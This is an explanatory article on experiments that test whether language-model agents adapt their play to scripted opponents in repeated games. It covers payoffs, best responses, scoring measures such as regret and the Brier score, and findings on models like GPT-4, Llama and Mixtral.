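# Whether language-model agents adapt their play to scripted opponents in repeated games

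## Repeated games, scripted opponents and best responses

A language model is a program that continues text, and a language-model agent is one used for a task in which it has to act, often alongside people or other programs. It is hard to judge from ordinary use whether an agent adapts to the party it is dealing with, because nobody knows what the ideal reply to a particular person would have been. Researchers avoid this problem by having a model play a simple game many times against a scripted opponent, or bot, which is a program that chooses its moves by a fixed rule. Because they know the rule, they can work out which reply earns the most and compare the model's play with it. Adaptation here means a change in play towards that reply, caused by the opponent's behaviour.

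### Three games and their payoffs

Game theorists use a payoff matrix to describe a two-player game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet shows how many points each player gets, with the row player's points listed first. The players move simultaneously, which means only that neither sees the other's move before choosing.

In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a large tournament of bots with the most common set of numbers:

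| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Other numbers give the same dilemma as long as they keep the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* writes this order as T > R > P > S, where the letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator. Experiments use different numbers, and *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used 10, 8, 5 and 0.

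Their paper also supplies numbers for the Battle of the Sexes, a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where:

| | Other picks football | Other picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Here no move is good whatever the other player does. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors, where a win usually scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.

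A best response is the move, or over several rounds the plan, that earns the most against a given opponent. When the opponent's move is uncertain, it is the one that earns the most on average. Suppose the football fan's partner picks football with probability q. Football then earns 10q on average and ballet earns 7(1 − q), so football is the better reply whenever q is above 7/17, or about 0.41. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the best response is paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25.

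A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances. A player who does this averages 0 against any opponent, including the rock-heavy one, against whom the best response averages 0.25 a round. A player can therefore follow the equilibrium strategy perfectly without adapting to the opponent.

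### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet repeatedly and can see the earlier rounds, a move can affect later payoffs because the other player can reward or punish it. Against a bot whose rule repays cooperation, it can be best to cooperate for most of a prisoner's dilemma match, even when the player knows which round is last. The well-known backward induction argument for defecting throughout such a match doesn't apply, because bots don't reason and the argument assumes two rational players. Those players would defect in the last round, since defection can't be punished later. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

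Many studies use the same few bots. The table takes its rules from Fontana, Pierri and Aiello's *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and adds the alternating bot. A bot is reactive if its moves depend on what the other player did. The last two columns give the best response to each bot and what it earns in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

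| Bot | Rule | Reactive? | Best response | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | No | Defect throughout | 50 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | No | Defect throughout | 10 |
| Random | Picks either move with equal chance | No | Defect throughout | 30 on average |
| Alternating | Changes its move every round | No | Defect throughout | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Yes | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 |
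| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good | Yes | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates first, repeats its move after earning 5 or 3, changes it after 1 or 0 | Yes | Cooperate nine times, then defect (other plans tie) | 32 |

Defecting against tit-for-tat immediately earns a player 5 points instead of 3, but the bot defects in the next round, leaving the player with 0 or 1 instead of a possible 3. The bot cannot retaliate against a defection in the last round. A player who defects throughout beats tit-for-tat by 14 points to 9, but 14 is less than half of the 32 points available. Tit-for-tat itself won Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament even though, as Harper and colleagues note, it can only draw or lose any single match. The analysis below therefore measures performance by points earned rather than matches won.

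The best reply to all four non-reactive bots is the same in this game, so no single one of them can show whether an agent adapts. In other games, the best reply can depend on the bot. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a player who prefers football scores 85 points over ten rounds by matching a partner who alternates between the two options, but only 50 by always choosing football.

Researchers choose these bots partly because people play like them. Fontana and colleagues picked strategies that accounted for more than 75% of human play in earlier experiments. Akata and colleagues added the alternating bot because people often settle into taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes. Many other bots are available, since the open-source library behind Harper and colleagues' tournament held over 200 strategies. Some bots learn, such as those in *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson,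 2026), which estimate what the model will do next and revise the estimate after every round. The more elaborate ones treat the model as a learner too. The game is a form of hide-and-seek with two actions, in which the seeker earns 1 for matching the hider's action and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. These programs count as bots in the same sense as tit-for-tat because the experimenter knows their learning rule.

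### How a language model plays

A model has no board and no buttons. It plays through its prompt, the text it receives as input. The experimenter writes the payoff matrix out as rules, adds a record of the rounds so far and ends with a request for a move. The model returns one, a program works out the bot's move and the points, and the record grows by a line before the next request. After two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with neutral letters for the moves, a prompt might read:

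> You are playing a game of ten rounds with another player. In each round you both choose F or J, and neither of you sees the other's choice beforehand. If you both choose F, you get 3 points each. If you both choose J, you get 1 point each. If one of you chooses J and the other F, the one with J gets 5 points and the one with F gets nothing. Try to collect as many points as you can over the whole game.
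>
> Round 1: you chose F and the other player chose F. You got 3 points and the other player got 3.
>
> Round 2: you chose J and the other player chose F. You got 5 points and the other player got 0.
>
> It is now round 3. Reply with F or J only.

If the model replies with J and the bot also chooses J, the next prompt is the same text with a third line of history. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply, do not change. Akata and colleagues therefore describe all learning about past rounds as in-context learning, meaning that it comes from the text in the prompt. Without the history, the model would be in the same position as in round 1.

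The setup varies between studies, and some of the differences matter. Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J so that loaded words like "defect" would not steer the choice, and asked for a single letter. Fontana and colleagues kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and asked for a reason with each move. Their games ran for 100 rounds, but they showed the model only the ten most recent rounds and running totals. They also tested whether the models understood the prompt by asking, for example, what the lowest possible payoff was and what player A did in round 5. This is a sensible precaution because a model that misreads the record will look as if it had failed to adapt. Whether the prompt gives the number of rounds also matters, since a player can only plan a profitable defection in the last round if it knows which round is last. The prompt normally omits what kind of opponent the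 model faces and the fact that the opponent is a bot.

### From history to payoff

Playing well against an unknown opponent takes several steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them. Xie and colleagues write the steps as a chain for each round t:

hₜ → q̂ₜ → BR(q̂ₜ) → aₜ → rₜ

Here h is the history, q̂ the forecast (the probability the player gives to the opponent's next move), BR the best response to that forecast, a the move the player actually makes and r the payoff. The payoff and both moves become part of the history for the next round. The formula has no term for identifying the opponent, which means inferring the opponent's rule from the history. Xie and colleagues treat identification as a process still to be investigated. It belongs between the history and the forecast, so the full order is history, identification, forecast, best response, move, payoff.

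In the prompt above, suppose a player initially considers the seven bots in the table equally likely. The other player has chosen F twice, which rules out the bot that always defects and the one that alternates. The random bot would choose F twice in a row only a quarter of the time, while the remaining four (always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift) would certainly have done so. Each of those four therefore now has a probability of 4/17, and the random bot has 1/17. In round 3, the bot that always cooperates will choose F again, the random bot may, and the other three will respond to the J of round 2 with J. The player should therefore expect F with a probability of about 26%.

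This forecast is not enough to determine the best response, however, because three of the bots are about to make the same move but call for different replies. Against tit-for-tat, choosing F in round 3 is worthwhile: the player scores nothing that round but gets back to 3 points a round. Grim trigger will never cooperate again, so J is the right choice from here on. Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation after one round in which both players choose J. The player needs to know a reactive bot's rule because the player's own moves affect what the bot does next. If the bot is non-reactive, a good forecast for each round is enough.

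Because the experimenter wrote the bot, each link can be checked against a correct answer. Suppose a seeker in hide-and-seek faces an opponent that will choose action 1 with a probability of 0.8. The correct forecast is 0.8, and the squared difference from 0.8 measures the error of any other forecast. The best response is action 1, which earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while action 0 earns −0.6. Choosing action 0 therefore has a regret of 1.2, which is the expected payoff lost by not choosing the best action. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that forecasts 0.55 is far off but still picks the right action and has no regret, while a model that forecasts 0.8 and then picks action 0 has no forecast error but a regret of 1.2. The payoff of a single round is the least informative measure, because even the right action loses one time in five.

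When opponents are scripted, an experimenter can find the best plan for a long game by having a computer try every sequence of moves, which isn't possible with a human partner. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) puts a model in a group with five bots that pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target, the players risk losing what they kept. When the bots always pay 2, the model can pay 20 in total and keep 20 for certain, or pay nothing and risk losing the 40 it keeps. Paying earns more on average when the risk of loss is above one half. The paper confirmed this, and the best responses to three other kinds of partner, by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of the model's moves (three possible payments in each of ten rounds).

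When the opponent's rule is known, researchers can also run two kinds of test. Live play measures what a model earns when its own moves shape the history it sees next, as in real interactions. In a fixed-history test, the model makes forecasts or choices on recorded games, so different models or prompts face the same evidence. Fixed-history tests are better than live play for identifying which step failed when a model does poorly.

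It was once enough to ask whether language models score well in repeated games, and some verdicts on that question are generous. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which pitted models against 240 classical strategies, calls them "highly adaptable". Xie and colleagues object that a good score does not establish that a model has inferred anything about its opponent's beliefs or intentions, the ability psychologists call theory of mind. The model may only be tracking which action comes up most often, or which of its own moves has scored well. The main question now is whether a model can extract useful information about the opponent from the history of play without help, and whether it then acts on that information.

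## How to tell adaptation from a good fixed habit

A player that defects in every round of the prisoner's dilemma ignores the history, yet against many opponents no player could score more. The table gives totals for ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Three columns show totals for players that follow a fixed rule, and the last shows what a player could score if it knew both the bot's rule and the number of rounds. The alternating bot cooperates first.

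| Bot | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Random (on average) | 30 | 15 | 21.75 | 30 |
| Alternating | 30 | 15 | 23 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 14 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| **Average** | 24.7 | 20 | 24.0 | 30.7 |

Against the random bot, each defection earns 5 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 3 a round. Against the alternating bot, ten defections earn five 5s and five 1s.

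A model that always defects gets a perfect score against the four non-reactive bots, even if it ignores everything they do. Against all six bots, it still earns 148 of the 184 available points, slightly more than tit-for-tat does. If the only bots are tit-for-tat and grim trigger, a player that always cooperates earns 30 of a possible 32 points. An average over several bots depends as much on the mix of bots as on the player, so it is better to compare the scores row by row. None of the three rules comes close to the maximum in every row. A model that defects against the bot that always cooperates, but cooperates with tit-for-tat, must be using the history somehow.

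An agent can react to its opponent and still move away from the best response, so a change in play is not enough to show adaptation. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) paired Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight language model, with a bot that defected at random with a set probability. The model usually defected in the first few rounds, then tended to switch to cooperation as the bot cooperated. Because the bot's moves did not depend on the model's, cooperating could not earn anything in return, and each switch gave up points.

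### Bots that the history cannot separate

Sometimes a model fails to identify its opponent because the history of play fits more than one bot. Two bots are observationally equivalent for a player if that player's own moves draw the same replies from both. A player who always defects sees both tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperate in round 1 and defect from then on, and the bot that always defects differs only in round 1. A player who always cooperates sees only cooperation from tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and the bot that always cooperates. If a player alternates, starting with a defection, tit-for-tat also alternates, starting with cooperation, and looks just like the alternating bot.

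A short record makes this worse. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played 30-round games but saw only the ten most recent rounds, as in Fontana and colleagues' experiments. If the model has defected from the start, tit-for-tat's one cooperative move drops out of the record in round 12. From then on, the record looks the same as one from a bot that always defects, so the model could not tell the two apart by reasoning. The model did mistake tit-for-tat for that bot more often as mutual defections accumulated. The paper acknowledges that some wrong labels are not errors of inference.

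In rock-paper-scissors, too, a bot that responds to the other player can look like one that never changes its move. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) includes three bots that respond to the other player's last move. One copies it, one plays the move that would have beaten it, and one plays the move that would have lost to it. Against someone who plays only rock, they settle into playing only rock, paper and scissors respectively. The player has to vary its own moves to find out that the bot is responding to them.

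In the prisoner's dilemma, finding out can be expensive. Suppose a player knows that it faces the bot that always cooperates, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. It can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 against any of them. Or it can try a defection in round 1, return to cooperation in round 2 and watch what the bot does:

- The bot that always cooperates still cooperates in round 2. The player now knows what it is facing, defects for the remaining eight rounds and finishes with 5 + 3 + 40 = 48.
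- Tit-for-tat defects in round 2 and cooperates again in round 3. The player finishes with 5 + 0 + 21 + 5 = 31.
- Grim trigger defects for good. The player finds this out in round 3, after two rounds at 0, and finishes with 5 + 0 + 0 + 7 = 12.

The trial gains 16 points against one bot, loses 1 against another, and loses 20 against grim trigger. If the three bots are equally likely, it loses about 1.7 points on average, so a player that never tries it is not making a mistake. If grim trigger is ruled out and the other two are equally likely, the trial gains 7.5 points on average. An experimenter therefore has to work out whether a trial was worth making before blaming a model for failing to identify the bot.

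### What each measure captures

In rock-paper-scissors, the usual measure is the win rate. It needs two reference points: the rate of a player who guesses and the rate of a player who knows the bot's rule. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, report both for 15 bots over games of 300 rounds. A guessing player wins a third of the time. The simpler bots in the study followed their rule with a probability of 90%, so a player who knew the rule would win about 90% of rounds. With w for the win rate, the share of the possible improvement that a player achieves is

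(w − w_chance) / (w_rule known − w_chance)

A 60% win rate against such a bot comes to (0.60 − 0.33) / (0.90 − 0.33), or about 47%. Without the upper reference point, a low win rate against a very noisy bot would look like a failure to detect its pattern.

Wang and colleagues also plot the win rate over the course of the game. A player that ignores the history can't learn a bot's pattern, so a rising curve is better evidence of adaptation than a high total. But the curve can be misleading when the bot reacts to the player's moves. Against tit-for-tat, a player that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, so its score per round falls even though its play never changes. And a model whose first guess happens to be the best response has no room to improve.

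Agreement with the best response, meaning the share of rounds in which the player chose the best available move, seems to avoid these problems, but it doesn't reflect how many points each mistake loses. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is the better choice in every round except the last, so the habitual defector agrees with the best response in one round out of ten. Against grim trigger, which defects in every round after the first defection, only the defector's first move is a mistake, so it agrees in nine rounds out of ten. It scores 14 points in both games, so one early mistake can lose as many points as nine.

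Regret weighs mistakes by what they cost. Xie and colleagues use the following formula for the regret of action a in round t, where Y is the opponent's move, drawn with its true probabilities, and u is the payoff:

Rₜ(a) = max over a′ of E[u(a′, Y)] − E[u(a, Y)]

E is the average over the opponent's possible moves. The formula covers only the next round, so it suits a fixed-history test, where the choice can't affect what follows, but not live play against a reactive bot. Defecting always earns more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a player that defects throughout against tit-for-tat would score perfectly on one-round regret, and one that cooperates for nine rounds would score worse. For reactive bots, regret has to be the best possible total for the whole game minus the total earned, which is 32 − 14 = 18 for the player that always defects.

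Forecasts need a separate score. If q̂ is the forecast probability that the opponent will choose action 1 and q is the true probability, the squared error is (q̂ − q)². When the experimenter has only the opponent's actual move y, recorded as 1 for action 1 and 0 otherwise, the Brier score, (q̂ − y)², can be used instead. Against a bot with q = 0.8, a perfect forecaster has a squared error of 0 but an average Brier score of 0.16, the lowest possible average, because the bot still chooses the other action one time in five. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.25.

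Even a small forecast error means little unless it is compared with the error of a constant forecast on the same rounds. On one set of recorded games in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek benchmark, a constant forecast of 0.5 had an average squared error of only 0.059, so a model with an error of 0.07 would have done worse than one that always forecast 0.5.

Payoff and forecast error can also come apart. In a game that pays +1 or −1 a round, the total over 50 rounds is

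50(2c − 1)

where c is the share of rounds that went the player's way. Winning 60% of rounds gives 10 points and winning half gives 0. Luck matters at this length: a player who guesses has a standard deviation of about 7 points in a single match, falling to about 1.6 for an average over 20 matches. A lead of 5 points means nothing in one match and a good deal in an average of 20.

Given a forecast q̂, the seeker in hide-and-seek expects to earn 2q̂ − 1 points from action 1 and 1 − 2q̂ from action 0. Action 1 is better whenever q̂ is above one half, so every forecast from 0.51 to 0.99 leads to the same move. Against an opponent with q = 0.8, a seeker that always forecasts 0.51 can expect 50(1.6 − 1) = 30 points over 50 rounds, the same as one that forecasts 0.8 exactly, although its squared error of 0.084 is hardly better than the 0.09 of a constant 0.5. When the true probability is close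 to one half, even a small error can lead to the wrong move, but this hardly affects the score. If the true probability is 0.52 and the forecast is 0.49, the wrong move lowers the expected score by only 0.08 points.

The dividing line depends on the payoffs. It was 7/17 in the Battle of the Sexes example, but a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has none, because defection gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. A model's choice in that round is therefore no evidence of what it expected the other player to do.

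### Simple players as a yardstick

A model may beat chance by a wide margin and still do nothing that a few lines of code could not. Running simple programs against the same bots can test this. The simplest useful program counts moves. If the opponent chose action 1 in k of the first n rounds, the program gives action 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) in the next round. The added numbers keep early forecasts away from 0 and 1. This program can identify a biased bot's most frequent move, but it is useless against a bot that alternates, since after two moves of each kind it forecasts 3/6. A transition counter keeps a separate tally for each preceding move, so it soon predicts the alternation correctly. If the tallies depend on the player's own last move instead, the same program can learn to predict tit-for-tat, provided the player has tried both moves.

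A win-stay lose-shift player is another useful comparison because it reacts without counting anything. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* ran one against the same randomly defecting bot as Mixtral. This player changes its move whenever the other side defects, so over a long game it defects about half the time, however often the bot does (unless the bot never defects). Mixtral settled on constant defection once the bot defected in more than half of the rounds. Win-stay lose-shift can't produce that pattern, so it doesn't explain Mixtral's play. Many other simple rules still could, such as defecting whenever most of the opponent's recent moves were defections.

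The fullest set of comparisons predates the current generation of models. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) used 43 bots from two programming competitions, with 1,000 rounds to a game and one point won or lost per round. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model only predicted the opponent's next move, and a program then played the move that beats it. The simple players included several versions of regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much more each move would have earned than the player did, and favours moves with high totals.

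| Player | Average points per game |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 |
| Regret matching, one tally for the whole game | 48 to 67 |
| A bot that predicts from chains of past moves (Markov5) | 111 |
| Regret matching, separate tallies for each pair of last moves | 165 to 178 |
| Chinchilla 70B with a programmed reply | 201 |
| Best competition bot (Greenberg) | 288 |

A program with no notion of what kind of opponent it faced earned up to 178 points, most of Chinchilla's 201. It kept only nine separate tallies, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. Chinchilla's score is therefore weaker evidence of opponent modelling than a comparison with random choice suggests. Chinchilla may have earned the other 23 points by using longer patterns, but the total alone can't confirm that. A simple program used for comparison also needs some care in its design, because any model would look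 good beside a very weak one. For example, the competition bot that always played against its opponent's most frequent move lost 342 points a game on average, and at least one rival beat it in almost every round.

Wang and colleagues searched automatically for short programs that reproduce the play of recent models. The programs that fitted Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 contain transition counters like those described above. The researchers treat these programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict a model's moves without working the way the model does. Still, a good fit means that these models mostly choose the moves that a player who counts transitions would choose.

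Another control varies what the player knows about its opponent. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a language model writes and revises a program to beat a fixed opponent over five rounds of 30 simulated games each. Depending on the condition, it gets only the rules of the game, a reconstruction of the opponent's code, or the code itself. If the model does no better with the real code than with the rules alone, knowing the opponent doesn't help in that game, and a high score there can't be evidence of opponent modelling. If the real code helps and the reconstruction doesn't, the problem is the reconstruction. Even with only the rules, the model can still adapt by revising its program after seeing the results of each round.

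### Opponents that punish a habit

A more direct test uses two bots that look alike but call for opposite replies. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) borrows such a pair from an earlier experiment with people. Both bots play rock-paper-scissors and base each move on the result of the last round. After a win, the first bot repeats its move 80% of the time, while the second switches 80% of the time to the move that its last one beats. After a loss, the first usually switches to the move that beats its last one, and the second usually repeats its move. After a tie, both choose at random.

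Suppose the player chose rock and lost to paper. The first bot will probably play paper again, so scissors is the best reply. The second will probably play rock, so paper is the best reply and scissors the worst. A player who always switches from rock to scissors after such a loss wins 80% of the following rounds against the first bot and loses 10%, a net gain of 0.7 wins per round. Against the second bot, the same player wins 10% and loses 80%, a net loss of 0.7 per round.

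The six models in the experiment had this habit, and many of them followed it after more than 60% of their losses. Over games of 50 rounds, they won an average of 4.50 more rounds than the first bot and 6.44 fewer than the second. People beat both bots, by 2.01 and 6.42 rounds. With only the first bot, Zheng and colleagues would have concluded that the models were better than people at exploiting an opponent. Luck is an unlikely explanation for either of the models' results, because each average covers 18 games, and a player guessing at random would normally average within about three rounds of zero over that many. The figures for single models are much less reliable, since each rests on three games per bot. Claude 3.7 was the only model to beat both bots, but it beat the second by just 0.67 rounds. All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how current models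 play, but the test would work on any model.

The same study also changed the payoffs to distinguish equilibrium play from guessing. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, either could lead a player to choose each move a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues gave rock a larger prize for beating scissors, which moves the equilibrium to one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Both people and models still chose each move about a third of the time, so the equal frequencies were not a sign that they had worked out the equilibrium.

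An experimenter can also change the bot's rule in the middle of a game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports such a test in the prisoner's dilemma. When a cooperative opponent switched to defecting, the model's cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. When the opponent switched to a mixture of cooperation and defection, the rate swung by about 5% in either direction and gradually settled. The paper treats the recovery curves as a measure of how fast a player adapts. That interpretation is doubtful, because if the new opponent defects whatever the model does, the best response is to defect for the rest of the game, and a return to cooperation is a return to the old habit.

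The test also depends on which rules the bot switches between. Defection is the best response both to a bot that always cooperates and to one that always defects, so a habitual defector would pass a test that switches between them without noticing the change. A switch from tit-for-tat to constant defection is better, because the best response changes from cooperation to defection. However, a player that follows tit-for-tat will make that change after a single round, so it has to be among the comparison programs. Switching between Zheng and colleagues' two bots would be harder to pass by habit, since the best reply to a loss is reversed and copying the opponent's last move doesn't help. It would also show how a model weighs old evidence. A transition counter that gives every past round the same weight needs about as many observations of the new rule as it has of the old one before its forecast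 changes, whereas a player that recognises a change of rule can discard the old observations much sooner.

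## Prisoner's dilemma: responses to cooperators, defectors and retaliators

An adaptive model would exploit a bot that always cooperates, defect against one that always defects, and keep cooperating with one that retaliates. These three outcomes need separate scores because a model that always plays the same move can produce any one of them.

Most experiments cover only part of this range. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports the most detailed results against retaliating bots, from seven tournaments that included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table compares its set-up with four others.

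| Study | Models | Rounds | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 10, known to the model | Always cooperate; always defect; defect once, then cooperate |
| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 | 100, known to the model | Cooperate at random with a set probability, from 0 to 1 |
| *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* | Mixtral 8x7B | Up to 50, unknown to the model | Defect at random with a set probability |
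| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | Random, with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round | Ten, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, but no constant cooperator or defector |
| *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* | Not named in the main text | 50, or random with a 5% chance of ending after each round | 240 classical strategies |

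None of the named models is current. The newest is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and several date from 2023 or earlier.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

In one experiment, GPT-4 played against a bot that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, then defected in every later round. It did the same when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the unit of payment, so a quirk of the prompt is unlikely to be the cause. Akata and colleagues, who ran the experiment, describe the model as unforgiving and selfish.

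Counting this as a failure is odd, because the bot would have cooperated in rounds 2 to 10 whatever GPT-4 did. With the study's payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 earned 90 points by cooperating in round 1 and then defecting nine times. Cooperating in every round would have earned it 72, and defecting in every round would have earned the maximum of 95.

But the agent could have played this way without adapting, since a player following grim trigger would have made the same moves. Suspicious tit-for-tat, a bot that defects in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move, would have been a better test. It looks the same as the other bot in the first two rounds, but a player scores more by forgiving it. A player that cooperates through round 9 and defects in round 10 scores 74 points against it, while one that never forgives the opening defection scores 50.

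Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 the bot's plan in advance to test whether it had failed to notice that the bot was cooperating again. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds and earned the maximum 95 points. Constant defection is the best response to the plan, but this result doesn't prove that the model worked that out. A grim-trigger player that knew about the first defection beforehand might have started retaliating one round earlier.

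They also told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-4 then resumed cooperating from round 3, much as people are more forgiving when they know that a partner can slip. Forgiveness makes sense with a retaliator that occasionally errs, since otherwise one slip leads to mutual defection for the rest of the game. Against this bot, GPT-4 gave up 2 points a round by forgiving, or 16 over the last eight rounds. Because the change came from a sentence in the prompt rather than from anything the bot did, it is not adaptation in the sense used here.

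Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium of a game with a known number of rounds, which follows from backward induction. This equilibrium doesn't explain GPT-4's play very well, because a player following it would also have defected in round 1. Constant defection is a poor reply to tit-for-tat, but it is the best reply to all three bots in the experiment, since none of them retaliates. The results therefore fit a player that follows the equilibrium from round 2, one that holds a grudge, or one that has correctly worked out the bot's strategy.

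The paper mainly criticizes GPT-4 for lowering the joint payoff. Two cooperators earn a total of 16 points a round, while a defector and a cooperator earn 10. This is a fair criticism of GPT-4 as a partner, but it does not show that GPT-4 adapts poorly.

### Unconditional cooperators

Fontana and colleagues told their models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and had each model play 100 games against each opponent. When the opponent always cooperated, Llama 3 cooperated in nearly every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that earns about 300 points in 100 rounds, while constant defection would have earned 500. When the opponent defected even occasionally, Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, so it exploited opponents that cooperated most of the time.

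A single fixed rule, grim trigger, explains why a model might cooperate with an opponent that never defects but mostly defect against one that defects in one round out of ten. A grim-trigger player cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects in every remaining round. In a 100-round game against the second opponent, it sees the first defection after ten rounds on average and defects for the other ninety. Fontana and colleagues statistically compared the models' moves with those of well-known strategies and found that grim trigger best matched Llama 3 at every level of opponent cooperation. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also resembled grim trigger against less cooperative opponents, but they were closer to constant cooperation once the opponent cooperated in more than about 60% of rounds.

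Because these opponents choose at random, it is easy to work out what cooperation costs. If the opponent cooperates with probability α, then on average

- defecting earns 5α + (1 − α) = 1 + 4α points a round,
- cooperating earns 3α points a round.

Each cooperative move gives up 1 + α points, which is 1 point against a constant defector (α = 0) and 2 against a constant cooperator (α = 1). All three models cooperated more as α rose, so they cooperated most when doing so gave up the most points. This looks like reciprocity towards an opponent that doesn't reciprocate, although the last ten rounds, which are all a model sees, may be too few to detect that.

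Mixtral showed a similar pattern with a very different prompt. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, the model chose between "project green" and "project blue" alongside an investment partner who was supposedly waiting in the next room. Over 250 games, its defection rate rose with the partner's along a roughly S-shaped curve. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 0, so cooperating gave up 2 points if the partner cooperated and 3 if the partner defected. Unlike in the Llama experiments, cooperating therefore gave up fewer points with a cooperative partner. The curves were still similar, which suggests that the models were reacting to the partner's cooperation and not weighing the payoffs, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

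The average curve hides a split in Mixtral's games against a partner that never defected. Mixtral defected in about 20% of rounds in one group of games and about 80% in the other, so an average cooperation rate of around 50% would describe neither group. These defection rates earn 5.4 and 6.6 points a round, out of a possible 7. The prompt and the partner's moves were the same in every game, and only the small amount of randomness in how the model chose its words differed. Adaptation to the partner therefore can't explain the difference between the groups.

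*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies. This result is hard to score because "highly cooperative" describes both tit-for-tat and the bot that always cooperates. Mutual cooperation is nearly ideal against tit-for-tat, but against the bot that always cooperates, a model loses points every round by not defecting.

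No model in these results starts out cooperating, finds that it can defect without being punished, and then exploits a partner that has never defected.

### Opponents that defect

The models did better at protecting themselves against a constant defector. Llama 2 moved to consistent defection within about five to ten rounds. Llama 3 also learned to defect, while GPT-3.5 did so more slowly and kept cooperating in about 20% of rounds. The change from cooperation to defection shows that these models were not following a completely fixed plan. But simple rules such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger also switch to defection, and they do so sooner, from round 2 onwards.

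Llama 2's success also depended on how much of the game's history it was given. When Fontana and colleagues gave it the full record, it defected for a while, then gradually went back to cooperating, and it cooperated in every round after about the 50th. Its opponent never cooperated, so it earned nothing in those rounds when it could have earned 1 point in each by defecting. A ten-round experiment would have missed this problem. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favors positive words such as "cooperate" and has difficulty using long prompts.

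Llama 2 kept defecting against a constant defector when the prompt included only the ten most recent rounds. Fontana and colleagues chose this window length because it produced the behaviour they expected against that opponent, so the result is partly a product of the design and is not independent evidence that Llama 2 can protect itself. The window length made no noticeable difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

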